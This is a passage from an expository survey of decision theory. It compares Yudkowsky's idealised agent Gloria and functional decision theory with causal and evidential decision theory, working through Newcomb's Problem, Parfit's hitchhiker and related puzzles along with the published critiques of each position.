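Gloria isn't a decision theory, because Yudkowsky doesn't say how she would work out the list if nobody gave it to her. He intended timeless decision theory to be a general method that reaches the same decisions as she does whenever the problem is decision-determined and the agent knows how the problem works.

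### Dynamic and reflective consistency

Gloria is dynamically consistent, meaning she always makes the choice she would have wanted to commit to in advance. A causal agent is not dynamically consistent, at least by Yudkowsky's standard, because on Sunday she would pay to be bound to take only one box, but on Monday she takes both.

Causal theorists can deny that this is inconsistent. Resolving on Sunday to take one box would cause the predictor to fill that box, but deciding on Monday to take one box would not. The agent always prefers more money to less, and she judges the two decisions differently because they have different effects.

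Yudkowsky replies that decisions should count as the same if they lead to the same outcome. In a decision-determined problem, someone who settled on one box a week ago has the same odds as someone who settles on it at the last second, because otherwise the odds would depend on when the person decided as well as on what they decided.

He supports this standard with the following argument. Suppose an agent must act at 9AM. She will favour act A if she thinks about it at 7AM and act B if she thinks about it at 8AM, although she learns nothing new in between. At 6AM she considers which decision algorithm she would like to have, caring only about the results. If A has the higher payoff, she would prefer an algorithm that still favours A at 8AM, and if B does, one that already favours B at 7AM. Either way, she would prefer a different algorithm from her own.

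An agent is reflectively inconsistent on a problem if she wishes she had a different algorithm for it. Gloria is never reflectively inconsistent on a decision-determined problem, because no other algorithm would lead her to a better decision.

Yudkowsky counts reflective inconsistency against an algorithm only on problems he considers fair. In one version of the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence reads a parent's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she chooses a box by alphabetical order. A parent who could rewrite her own mind would immediately replace her usual way of deciding, but this inconsistency wouldn't show that her usual way was flawed. The problem isn't decision-determined, because picking the right box for some other reason wouldn't save her daughter.

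Reflective consistency can also be too easy to achieve. Someone might value causal reasoning for its own sake so highly that no prize could make her want to give it up. According to Yudkowsky, Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only the transparent box. An agent this proud would never want a different algorithm, so her consistency doesn't show how well she chooses. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents who care only about what they end up with.

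Yudkowsky illustrates this with Reena, a causal agent who can make resolutions she cannot break. Reena expects to meet predictors someday but doesn't know what problems they will set her, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. She and Gloria already agree in action-determined problems. He concludes that Reena has turned herself entirely into Gloria.

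That conclusion is too strong. As Yudkowsky and Soares later acknowledged, CDT tells an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but to keep using it in any that have already begun. If a predictor examined Reena on Monday and she makes her resolution on Tuesday, the resolution can't affect Monday's forecast. By her own reasoning, she should make an exception for that predictor and take both of its boxes, whereas Gloria would make no exception.

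### Determinative symmetry

Yudkowsky explains Gloria's success by a property he calls determinative symmetry. An agent has this property if every part of the outcome that she believes depends on her decision also affects how she decides.

In one example, Randy must press one of two buttons at 7AM on Monday. The brown button gives him $1,000. The orange button gives him $10,000 but cancels a $1,000,000 deposit that would otherwise reach his account on Wednesday.

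| | Monday | Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown button | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Orange button | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

If Randy considers everything in the table, he presses the brown button. Wednesday's deposit can't influence his choice on Monday, but his belief about it can, because he already has that belief. Now suppose he knows about the deposit, which also depends on his choice, but for some odd reason never considers it. He compares $1,000 with $10,000, presses the orange button, and ends up $991,000 poorer than somebody who considered both days.

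Yudkowsky thinks causal agents make this mistake in Newcomb's Problem. They know that the sort of decision they make determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box, but unlike Gloria, they don't let that knowledge affect the decision.

The comparison shows what the causal agent leaves out, but a causal theorist won't accept that leaving it out is a mistake. She thinks Randy should consider the deposit because pressing the orange button causes him to lose it, whereas taking both boxes doesn't cause anybody to lose anything.

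### What Gloria has to know

Yudkowsky makes these claims about Gloria only for problems that are completely decision-determined and whose mechanism she fully knows.

The first condition excludes not only trick cases such as the Alphabetical Box but also the gum problem, where no single list of odds applies to everybody. A causal agent can give good advice on the gum problem, but Gloria, as Yudkowsky defines her, cannot. So although Gloria's class includes every action-determined problem, she can't replace causal reasoning everywhere it works.

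The second condition matters because a wrong list can lead her to a bad decision. If she thought a predictor was right 90% of the time when it actually guessed by tossing a coin, she would take one box and get $1,000 less on average than by taking both. Even if both conditions hold, it remains open whether any one algorithm could do what Gloria does in every decision-determined problem.

An agent that has to learn from experience may never discover the best decision. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, usually assume that a program's environment responds only to the actions it actually takes. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, discuss environments that respond to the program's policy, its general way of choosing actions. They cite Bell and colleagues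 (2021), who showed that in such environments, programs that learn the value of each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies and may miss the best one. A ratifiable policy still looks best to an agent that already follows it.

Newcomb's Problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a program takes one box in 30% of rounds, and the predictor knows this and fills the opaque box in a random 30% of rounds. The program then averages $300,000 when it takes one box and $301,000 when it takes both. It learns to take both more often, so the predictor fills the box less often. Taking both still pays $1,000 more, so the program ends up always taking both and getting $1,000 a round. It would have earned $1,000,000 a round by always taking one box.

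Aryal and colleagues built a program that compares policies by their worst-case results, and it found the best strategy in Newcomb's Problem. Like Gloria, it evaluates what a whole policy would achieve rather than what each action has achieved so far.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A causal theorist might not mind losing to Gloria if predictors existed only in philosophy papers, so Yudkowsky turns to a more realistic story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive. He knows that he never does anything that would leave him worse off, and that paying once he is home would leave him worse off. He is also a very bad liar, so the driver sees that he won't keep his promise and leaves him there.

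In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, the driver wants $1,000 and can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. They argue that CDT and EDT agents both end up in the desert. Once in the city, a CDT agent would see that paying gains him nothing, and an EDT agent would see that learning he had paid would be bad news. Both can work this out beforehand, so neither can honestly promise to pay.

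If the driver is equally accurate about people who will pay and people who won't, the average losses are:

- Someone who will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Someone who won't: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

It is hard to accuse the driver of rewarding irrationality, as Gibbard and Harper accused Newcomb's predictor of doing. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue would cost her $20 in food and gas and the reward is $100, so a selfish driver should stop whenever she thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. She cares what the man will do only because it affects her profit.

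A causal agent can do well in some versions of the story. If the driver judges the man only by his reputation, her decision depends on what he has already done, and a causal agent who expects to need other people's trust will keep his promises to earn it. He might likewise take one box in a series of Newcomb problems, giving up $1,000 in one round to improve his chance of $1,000,000 in the next.

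But this works only if the predictor relies on past behaviour. Suppose instead that it is right 90% of the time whatever the person's history, even about somebody who takes one box five times and then takes both. Taking one box now won't make its later forecasts more favourable, so a causal agent takes both every time. He also takes both every time if everyone knows that there will be exactly five rounds and the predictor can follow his reasoning. In the fifth round he takes both, since he has no later forecast to influence. The predictor will expect this whatever he does in the fourth round, so the agent has nothing to gain by taking one box then, and the same argument applies to the third, the second and the first.

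A driver who meets a stranger is likely to judge him by his face and voice as well as his past. Yudkowsky imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny facial movements. If the stranger's intentions show even slightly before he acts on them, the problem isn't action-determined.

Parfit's hitchhiker isn't strictly decision-determined. Two men who would both refuse to pay could have different chances of a ride, since some people blush more easily than others, perhaps because of how they reason, and some sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay. A man might even do best by falsely believing that he will pay, convincing the driver, and then keeping the money.

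Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-contaminated" when how others treat people in advance depends partly on those people's decisions and partly on other things about them. Gloria's response to the realistic version of the hitchhiking problem is "not applicable", so her success in Newcomb's Problem doesn't prove that paying the driver is best. To conclude that, one must assume that what the hitchhiker will do affects his chance of a ride enough to justify the cost, and that he can't fool the driver in some cheaper way.

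### Predictors barely better than chance

Yudkowsky thinks that any contamination, however slight, counts against CDT. If a predictor can do 0.0001 better than chance, he writes, CDT is "arguably the wrong way to calculate expected utility".

In Newcomb's Problem, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above a threshold. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general formula for it as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. The threshold is 50.05% with the usual prizes, and it rises as the prizes get closer in value. Neal notes that it is 55% if the large prize is only ten times the small one.

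If the predictor's mistakes are random, Gloria's threshold is the same.

| Accuracy | One box | Both boxes | Gloria's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both |
| 50.01% | $500,100 | $500,900 | Both |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | Tie |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | One |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | One |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | One |

When a predictor is 0.0001 better than chance, and so right 50.01% of the time, Gloria takes both boxes, as a causal agent does, but the two calculate different gains. The causal agent thinks she gains $1,000 by taking both. Gloria thinks she gains $800, because taking both also lowers the chance of finding the million by 0.02 percentage points, which reduces her expected winnings by $200. Yudkowsky is right that CDT gives a different number, and he allows that the two agents may still make the same choice. But he understates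 the difference when he says that the causal calculation will be off "by a factor of 0.0001". The causal calculation overstates the gain from taking both boxes by a quarter, because even a tiny change in the probability of winning $1,000,000 matters when the gain is only about $1,000.

A larger prize would also change the decision, even with the same predictor. If the opaque box could hold $10,000,000, then at 50.01% accuracy one-boxing would be worth $5,001,000 and two-boxing $5,000,000. For the hitchhiker, the accuracy threshold is about 50.025%, lower than in the standard Newcomb's Problem because he pays only if he gets the ride. If the driver were right 50.01% of the time, the hitchhiker would do slightly better by being someone who refuses to pay.

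Few people's intuitions follow these thresholds. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, even though Gloria calculates that taking one box is then worth $199,000 more. Neal disagrees with Nozick and thinks many people would still take one box.

Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes however accurate the predictor was, pointed out the low threshold to show that Newcomb problems are common. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who can't communicate may each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 only if the other declines the thousand. If they are even slightly alike, one prisoner's choice is evidence about the other's, and weak evidence can be enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. But passing Lewis's threshold doesn't guarantee that Gloria would decline the thousand. The prisoners might choose alike only because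 they had the same upbringing, which would be a background feature like the gene in the gum problem.

Another reason Yudkowsky cares about very small influences is that some choices are a matter of degree, such as how much money to put into each of several investments, and a small change in the expected values can slightly change the best choice. Suppose an agent picks a number *x* between 0 and 100 and receives 100*x* − *x*² dollars. The best number is 50. If a perfect predictor also pays her 20 cents in advance for each unit of the number it forecasts, a causal agent treats that payment as fixed and still picks 50, while Gloria picks 50.1.

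Gloria earns $2,510.01 instead of $2,510.00, an advantage of only one cent. Near the best choice, small errors reduce earnings very little, and halving the predictor's payment would reduce Gloria's advantage to a quarter of a cent. Yudkowsky says that taking such influences into account has no obvious drawback, which is true for Gloria because she knows their exact size. A person who had to guess their size could easily lose more than a cent by guessing wrong.

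## Can a causal decision theorist reject the comparison?

A causal theorist can agree that one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and still deny that the difference counts against her. Her reply, which philosophers call the opportunity defence, is that she took the best option available to her and the typical one-boxer did not. When she chose, the opaque box was almost certainly empty, so she could have $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. A typical one-boxer could have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and he took the smaller sum.

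Wells illustrates the defence in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* with a puzzle called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb’s problem, but an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and usually gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Green stays poor despite choosing well, and Blue gets rich despite giving up $1,000 a month.

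Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains and predicts one-boxing for those with a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He thinks that paying people for having E is like paying them for having blue eyes, and that one-boxers are richer only because they more often have the chance to win a million.

Bluecomb isn't decision-determined, since a green-eyed person who takes one box usually gets nothing. Whether the brain-scan version is decision-determined depends on which people the predictor gets wrong. If some people have E and take both boxes, E is a background feature, like handedness in the case where the predictor was always wrong about left-handed people. If people have E exactly when they will take one box, and the scanner's only errors are random, everyone who takes one box has the same odds.

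The opportunity defence doesn't need such exceptions, though. Even if nobody with a full box had ever taken both, a causal theorist would say that anyone with a full box would have received $1,001,000 by doing so. She can add that Yudkowsky reasons the same way about vaccines when he counts the one day of sickness that a GB person would have had from vaccine B, although nobody had tried it.

Yudkowsky could answer that a GB person keeps her genotype whichever vaccine she picks, so the mechanism gives a result for each choice. With a perfect predictor, the mechanism gives no result for someone who takes both boxes and finds the million. To get a result, we have to imagine a person who is going to take one box when the predictor examines her at 7AM but takes both at 8AM. The causal theorist thinks we should imagine this, because at 8AM the predictor has finished examining her but she has not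 yet chosen.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper concluded from Newcomb's Problem that if someone predicts behaviour well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly", irrational people will get rich. Lewis quotes this with approval, but preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the payment.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, denies that the predictor rewards people for irrationality. The predictor pays people it expects to take one box, and it would still pay them if one-boxing were rational. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the choice it pays for happens to be irrational. On that reading their moral is consistent, but it can't persuade a one-boxer, because it assumes that two-boxing is rational.

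Lewis came to a similar conclusion. He had hoped everyone could agree that a predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turned out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor that reverses the usual policy and leaves the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. The predictor announces this policy, and the chooser trusts its accuracy.

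According to EDT, taking one box is better if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. There are then three possibilities:

- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers only. One-boxing then makes the million almost certain, so EDT recommends it after all.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the million goes to two-boxers only, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
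- If the choices tie, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they don't tie.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor could exist. Followers of EDT who know the rules can never expect the choice they reject to be the one that makes people rich. They can therefore keep treating wealth as a sign of rationality, and two-boxers can keep denying that it is one, without either side contradicting itself. Lewis called this a standoff.

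### Rachel and Irene

The philosopher James Joyce defended two-boxing in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with a version of the problem that has no boxes. A psychologist stops someone on a Monday and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in her bank account if he predicted she would refuse, and nothing if he predicted she would accept. Greene, who favours one-boxing, praises this version for making it obvious that refusing the $1,000 on Monday gains her nothing.

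Joyce imagines that Rachel accepts the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Irene, now a millionaire, asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel replies that she isn't the type the psychologist expects to refuse. She and the psychologist both knew this, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits she does, but says she wishes for Irene's options and doesn't endorse her choice.

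Yudkowsky quoted this exchange in his 2008 post on Newcomb's Problem and judged it by his rule about envy. The psychologist doesn't care about Irene's genes or how she reached her decision. Rachel only needs to wish to be someone who refuses the money, and Yudkowsky thinks that amounts to envying a choice she could have made herself.

Wells disagrees. He compares a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer with Green, who would like blue eyes but does not want to choose as Blue does.

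The comparison is weaker than it looks. If Green had blue eyes, Green could take both boxes every month and usually leave with $1,001,000. Rachel can't expect anything similar. She would most like to be someone who seems certain to refuse and then accepts, but if the psychologist is right 99% of the time, only one in a hundred people who accept the money will have been expected to refuse it. She is therefore very unlikely to get Irene's options unless she also makes Irene's choice. But this doesn't settle what she should do on Monday, when she can't change what the psychologist saw on Friday, just as Green can't change eye colour.

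Another objection to the opportunity defence comes from work on free will. In a Frankfurt case, a man makes a decision entirely for his own reasons. Unknown to him, another person stands ready to force that decision if he shows signs of wavering, but never needs to step in. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who says this can't also use the opportunity defence. A causal theorist could avoid the objection by insisting that the man did have the opportunity.

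### Which facts should stay fixed?

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned the taunt about riches into an explicit argument in 2012. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), they start from the fact that one-boxers get more on average. They argue that since everyone can see this in advance, CDT tells people to take an option that foreseeably does worse.

Critics reply with the opportunity defence. They suggest that a fair comparison would be between people who differ only in their decisions and in whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides can accept this rule, but they apply it differently because they disagree about what a decision makes a difference to.

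One can always split people into groups by some background fact, such as whether they carry a gene or whether their box is full. The dispute is about which splits matter. The table uses the 99% predictor and the gum population of 1,000 people.

| Facts held fixed | Newcomb's Problem | Gum problem |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the act can't influence (CDT) | Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead | Chewers do better, with or without the gene |
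| What the agent knows when choosing (EDT) | One-boxers are $979,000 ahead | Non-chewers' death rate is 70 points lower |
| Everything that doesn't depend on the sort of decision the agent makes (Yudkowsky) | One-boxers are $979,000 ahead | Chewers do better, with or without the gene |

Yudkowsky holds the gene fixed but not the contents of the box, because only the contents depend on the sort of decision people make. This leads to taking one box and chewing gum, the combination many people find natural. But a causal theorist will ask why he lets the contents vary when nothing the chooser does at 8AM can change them.

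In a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz says that nobody can answer such questions without assuming the conclusion. He thinks a comparison must hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the box, but admits that he can't defend this from neutral premises. He agrees with Ahmed that two-boxers have no such defence, but says that Ahmed and the supporters of functional decision theory have none either.

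Everyone needs some restriction on which comparisons count, though. In an example of Schwarz's, a dinner host offers supporters of CDT a five-star menu and supporters of EDT only rotten rat meat or stale bread. The CDT supporters' better meals are no evidence for CDT.

### Whose long run?

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants. Erica takes one box and wins $1,000,000, while Chloe takes both and wins $10,000, the amount in the transparent box. The show's predictor is 90% reliable. Erica says the right test is how much each of them would make on average if she faced the same choice many times and always chose the same way.

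Chloe answers that she and Erica would be playing in different conditions. Erica's opaque box would be full 90% of the time, and Chloe's only 10% of the time.

| | Box full 90% of the time (Erica) | Box full 10% of the time (Chloe) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $910,000 | $110,000 |

Erica compares her own $900,000 with Chloe's $110,000. Chloe wants to compare the two choices within a single column, where taking both boxes always pays $10,000 more.

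But Chloe's method goes wrong in another of the show's games. There are two doors, one black and one white. The predictor, which is right 80% of the time, puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the contestant not to open. A contestant who always opens the black door averages $20, but the white door would have brought her $80 on average under the same conditions. The same is true with the colours reversed, so by Chloe's method both choices are wrong.

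Chloe then tries comparing strategies as if nobody were predictable. Erica objects that this ignores something Chloe knows, and gives an example. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is 90% reliable. Chloe's new method allows her to take X seven-eighths of the time, which earns her $11.25 on average, while Erica earns $20 by always taking Y.

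Chloe finally decides to judge a choice by how much money it wastes, meaning how much better the alternative would have done under the conditions the chooser actually faces. By this measure, one-boxers waste $10,000 and two-boxers waste nothing. Choosing either door wastes $60, so both are acceptable. Taking X wastes $10, because Y would have brought $20 instead of an average of $10. Taking Y wastes $70, because X would have brought an average of $90 instead of $20.

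Chloe takes X and makes half as much as Erica. She accepts this because she thinks a rational person tries to create wealth by choosing well, and doesn't take credit for wealth the predictor supplied. Her position is consistent, but it gives up the usual link between choosing well and doing well, even in a small game where both players know all the odds. If the predictor's mistakes are random, the envelope game is decision-determined, and people who always take Y will average twice as much as people who always take X.

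### When followers of EDT end up poorer

Evidential theorists who appeal to average winnings must deal with cases where their own theory loses. Schwarz describes a baseball betting case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before the bettor chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

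Under EDT, she should back the Red Sox if she hears that she will win, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. She should also back them if she hears that she will lose, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist always backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

Ahmed replies that what is foreseeable depends on what the agent knows when she chooses. Once she knows that her bet will win, the Red Sox offer the better foreseeable return. Schwarz objects that this means judging decisions by EDT's own standard. If so, the argument from average winnings is circular and can't support EDT.

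Lewis looked for a case where the taunt would work against one-boxers and found none. Wells offers one in which everybody has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. A player must take the box, but can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Taking it for free gains $1,000 on average and paying loses $2,000, so the choice should be easy.

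Wells then adds a light, controlled by a predictor that forecasts after the coin toss whether the player will pay for the box. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the predictor turns the light off. Otherwise it tosses a coin to decide. The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

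Suppose the predictor is perfect. These are the average results among players who see the light in each state.

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | gain $3,000 | gain $2,667 |
| Light off | lose $3,667 | lose $4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and the player is going to pay, the box must contain the cheque, since the predictor always turns the light off for people who pay and have the bill. If she is going to take the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three. So under EDT she should pay when the light is on, and the table shows that she should also pay when it is off.

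Yet people who pay do worse overall, because the light is on for them only a quarter of the time, compared with three-quarters of the time for people who take the box for free. An evidential theorist can work out beforehand that if she looks at the light, she will pay $3,000 for the box and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains $1,000 on average.

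The evidential theorist can't use the opportunity defence, because the contents of the box depend only on a fair coin. The problem is also decision-determined, since any given plan gives everyone the same odds. Yudkowsky and Wells therefore have the same reason to blame the evidential theorist's losses on her decisions. They disagree about Newcomb's Problem because only Wells requires that people have the same chance of a full box whatever they are going to choose.

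Wells considers the reply that his evidential theorist loses only because she can't commit to a plan in advance. If she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, she would do as well as anyone. He answers that the causal theorist can't commit in advance either and still makes money, so this inability can't explain the difference in their results.

Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two players aren't in the same position when they decide whether to look. One knows she will follow EDT afterwards and the other knows she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson points out that this is also true in Newcomb's Problem, where a causal theorist expects an empty box and an evidential theorist expects a full one. If the difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes Ahmed's unfair too.

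### Weatherson's coin game

Weatherson designed another game to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A player sees how a coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon is excellent at predicting what the player plans to announce for each result, and it guesses at random if it can't infer anything about the coin from her announcement. The player's winnings, in units of value, are as follows.

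| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, Down | 44 | 0 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, an evidential theorist reasons that if she says Down, the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, so she will get 44. If she says Up, the demon will have expected Up either way and will have to guess, so she will average 34. So she says Down, but her plan also lets the demon infer heads whenever she says Up. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

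A causal theory that Gallow has defended recommends Up after tails. It compares what the player would gain by saying Up if the demon had expected Up (34 instead of 22) with what she would lose by saying Up if the demon had expected Down (40 instead of 44). The possible gain of 12 outweighs the possible loss of 4. If a player always says Up, the demon has to guess, so she sometimes wins the 400 and averages 127.

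Weatherson doesn't claim that this vindicates Gallow's theory. The 400 prize is available only after heads, when both theories recommend the same choice, and it is irrelevant to what either theory recommends after tails. Yet its size determines which theory's followers make more money. If it were below 60, the evidential theorist would make more.

Weatherson concludes that average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game started. That is a strange test for EDT and most versions of CDT, since under both, the player should consider only what can still happen. He allows that people who judge whole plans from the start, as functional decision theorists do, might consistently use the test.

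### Offers that a causal theorist should refuse

A causal decision theorist who leaves Newcomb's Problem with $1,000 is still better off than when she arrived. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which she voluntarily loses money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both the buyer and the seller know this. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. He therefore loses an average of 25 cents if he buys a box and nothing if he doesn't.

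Under CDT, he should buy a box. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one must contain $3. Before he chooses, he must therefore give at least one of them a probability of 50% or more of being full. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, for a profit of at least 50 cents. As soon as he has picked it, he realises that it is probably empty.

The opportunity defence doesn't work well here. The buyer could have gained $2, because one of the boxes contained $3, and he could also have bought nothing. In Newcomb's Problem, a two-boxer with an empty box at least got the most she could.

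In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday the buyer can pay 20 cents to avoid receiving the offer on Tuesday. He knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He loses the 20 cents for certain, although he could have kept all his money by saying no on both days.

One reply is that nobody could predict a careful causal theorist well enough to do this. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents from one of them, but would actually lose about 5.5 cents on average. They add that people are somewhat predictable even when it hurts them, as in rock-paper-scissors.

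The buyer might toss a coin to decide. But a seller who could see the toss could empty both boxes whenever the buyer tossed a coin, and under CDT, the buyer should then not toss one.

Causal theorists can also say that it is normal for their advice to change over time, as it does in Newcomb's Problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence in Newcomb's Problem, because the chooser loses her influence over the box when she is examined. But the chooser loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction was complete before the first choice.

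Some versions of CDT avoid the loss. For example, the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If he judged each purchase by its lowest expected value across these sets, he would buy nothing, and he could still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. So the case is a serious problem for standard CDT, but a causal theorist can solve it without becoming a one-boxer.

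Wells's evidential theorist and this buyer make the same kind of mistake. Each pays a fee to avoid a situation where they expect to choose badly by their present standards. Wells's answer about binding applies to both, since an evidential buyer who can't bind himself would also keep his 20 cents. If the seller's mistakes are random, both problems are also decision-determined. Anyone who picked the plan with the highest average payoff, as Gloria does, would avoid both fees.

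### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene thinks the two sides disagree because they are imagining different experiments. A pharmacist testing a drug varies the treatment and holds everything else constant. Decision theorists can do the same, but they have to choose what to vary. If they vary the act, everything before the act stays the same, and taking both boxes gains $1,000. If they vary the decision theory someone follows, the experiment starts when she adopts the theory, so the predictor can respond to it, and people whose theory recommends one box end up with more money.

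The second experiment still measures cause and effect, so a causal theorist can accept its results. It also gives a sensible result in the lesion case. Adopting a theory that forbids smoking wouldn't prevent the lesion, so it would only deprive people of the pleasure of smoking. Greene's approach therefore recommends taking one box and smoking, which Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend.

Greene favours testing theories because he finds it odd that being rational should hold people back once we remove differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck. He excludes cases in which people win or lose because of the theory they follow, such as a demon that kills causal theorists. His condition resembles the requirement that a problem be decision-determined but is weaker, since a problem that pays people for their genes could still meet his condition.

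His method also gives a different result if the predictor made its forecast before the chooser was born. Nothing she adopts can then influence the forecast, and Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced her rather than how rationally she decides. Under Yudkowsky's criterion, the problem is still decision-determined if the forecast is accurate and depends only on the sort of decision she will make.

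*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) accepts that we can evaluate theories and dispositions as well as acts, but denies that the best disposition always produces the right act. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent's king, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb such as keeping her queen back early on. Similarly, CDT could be the correct standard for judging acts even if people who tried to follow it did badly. MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to each thing we evaluate, including acts and dispositions. It might then be best to be a cooperative person even if a particular act of cooperation was a mistake.

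Judging dispositions separately from choices lets a causal theorist explain one-boxers' wealth without giving up two-boxing. But she then has to tell people to become the sort of person who will make what she considers the wrong choice. Yudkowsky regards that as a defect in a theory of choice, while MacAskill thinks it just follows from judging two different things.

### Can payoffs measure rationality?

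Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory (FDT) earns more utility than its rivals. MacAskill objects that they mean different things by this in different places: sometimes what followers of the theory earn over their lives, sometimes average results when a dilemma repeats, and sometimes results in situations the agent isn't in. He also argues that the best theory to follow depends on the world. For example, if a society burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope his child followed a different theory.

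Yudkowsky and Soares would call that society unfair, and it fails the test for a decision-determined problem. But MacAskill thinks that success on "fair" problems is weak evidence until someone defines the class and explains why it matters. Yudkowsky partly defined the class in 2010, but his definition doesn't show why the class matters, because a causal theorist can understand it and still see no reason to judge her choices by it.

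Schwarz makes the same point in *On Functional Decision Theory* about Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that the outcome of a fair dilemma depend only on the agent's behaviour. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's Problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can see a sense in which FDT usually does better over the long run on fair problems, but he considers it a special sense that suits FDT.

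He also gives a case in which he thinks following FDT makes people's lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a causal theorist in his position stays childless and happy.

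One commenter replied that followers of FDT who decided otherwise would tend not to be born, so a survey of those who exist leaves out the people the policy was supposed to help. Schwarz was not persuaded. He thinks it's better to ask which theory gives good results across many decision problems, however people came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this is the right test.

Schwarz also argues that evolution or an engineer could produce successful agents by changing what they want rather than their decision theory. If two prisoners each care about the other's sentence as much as their own, then under CDT each should stay silent, and a proud man may refuse to pay a blackmailer even if paying would cost him less. This might explain why cooperative people do well in ordinary life. But it doesn't answer the question about Newcomb's Problem, where the chooser wants only money and,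 as Schwarz says, a causal theorist would still take both boxes.

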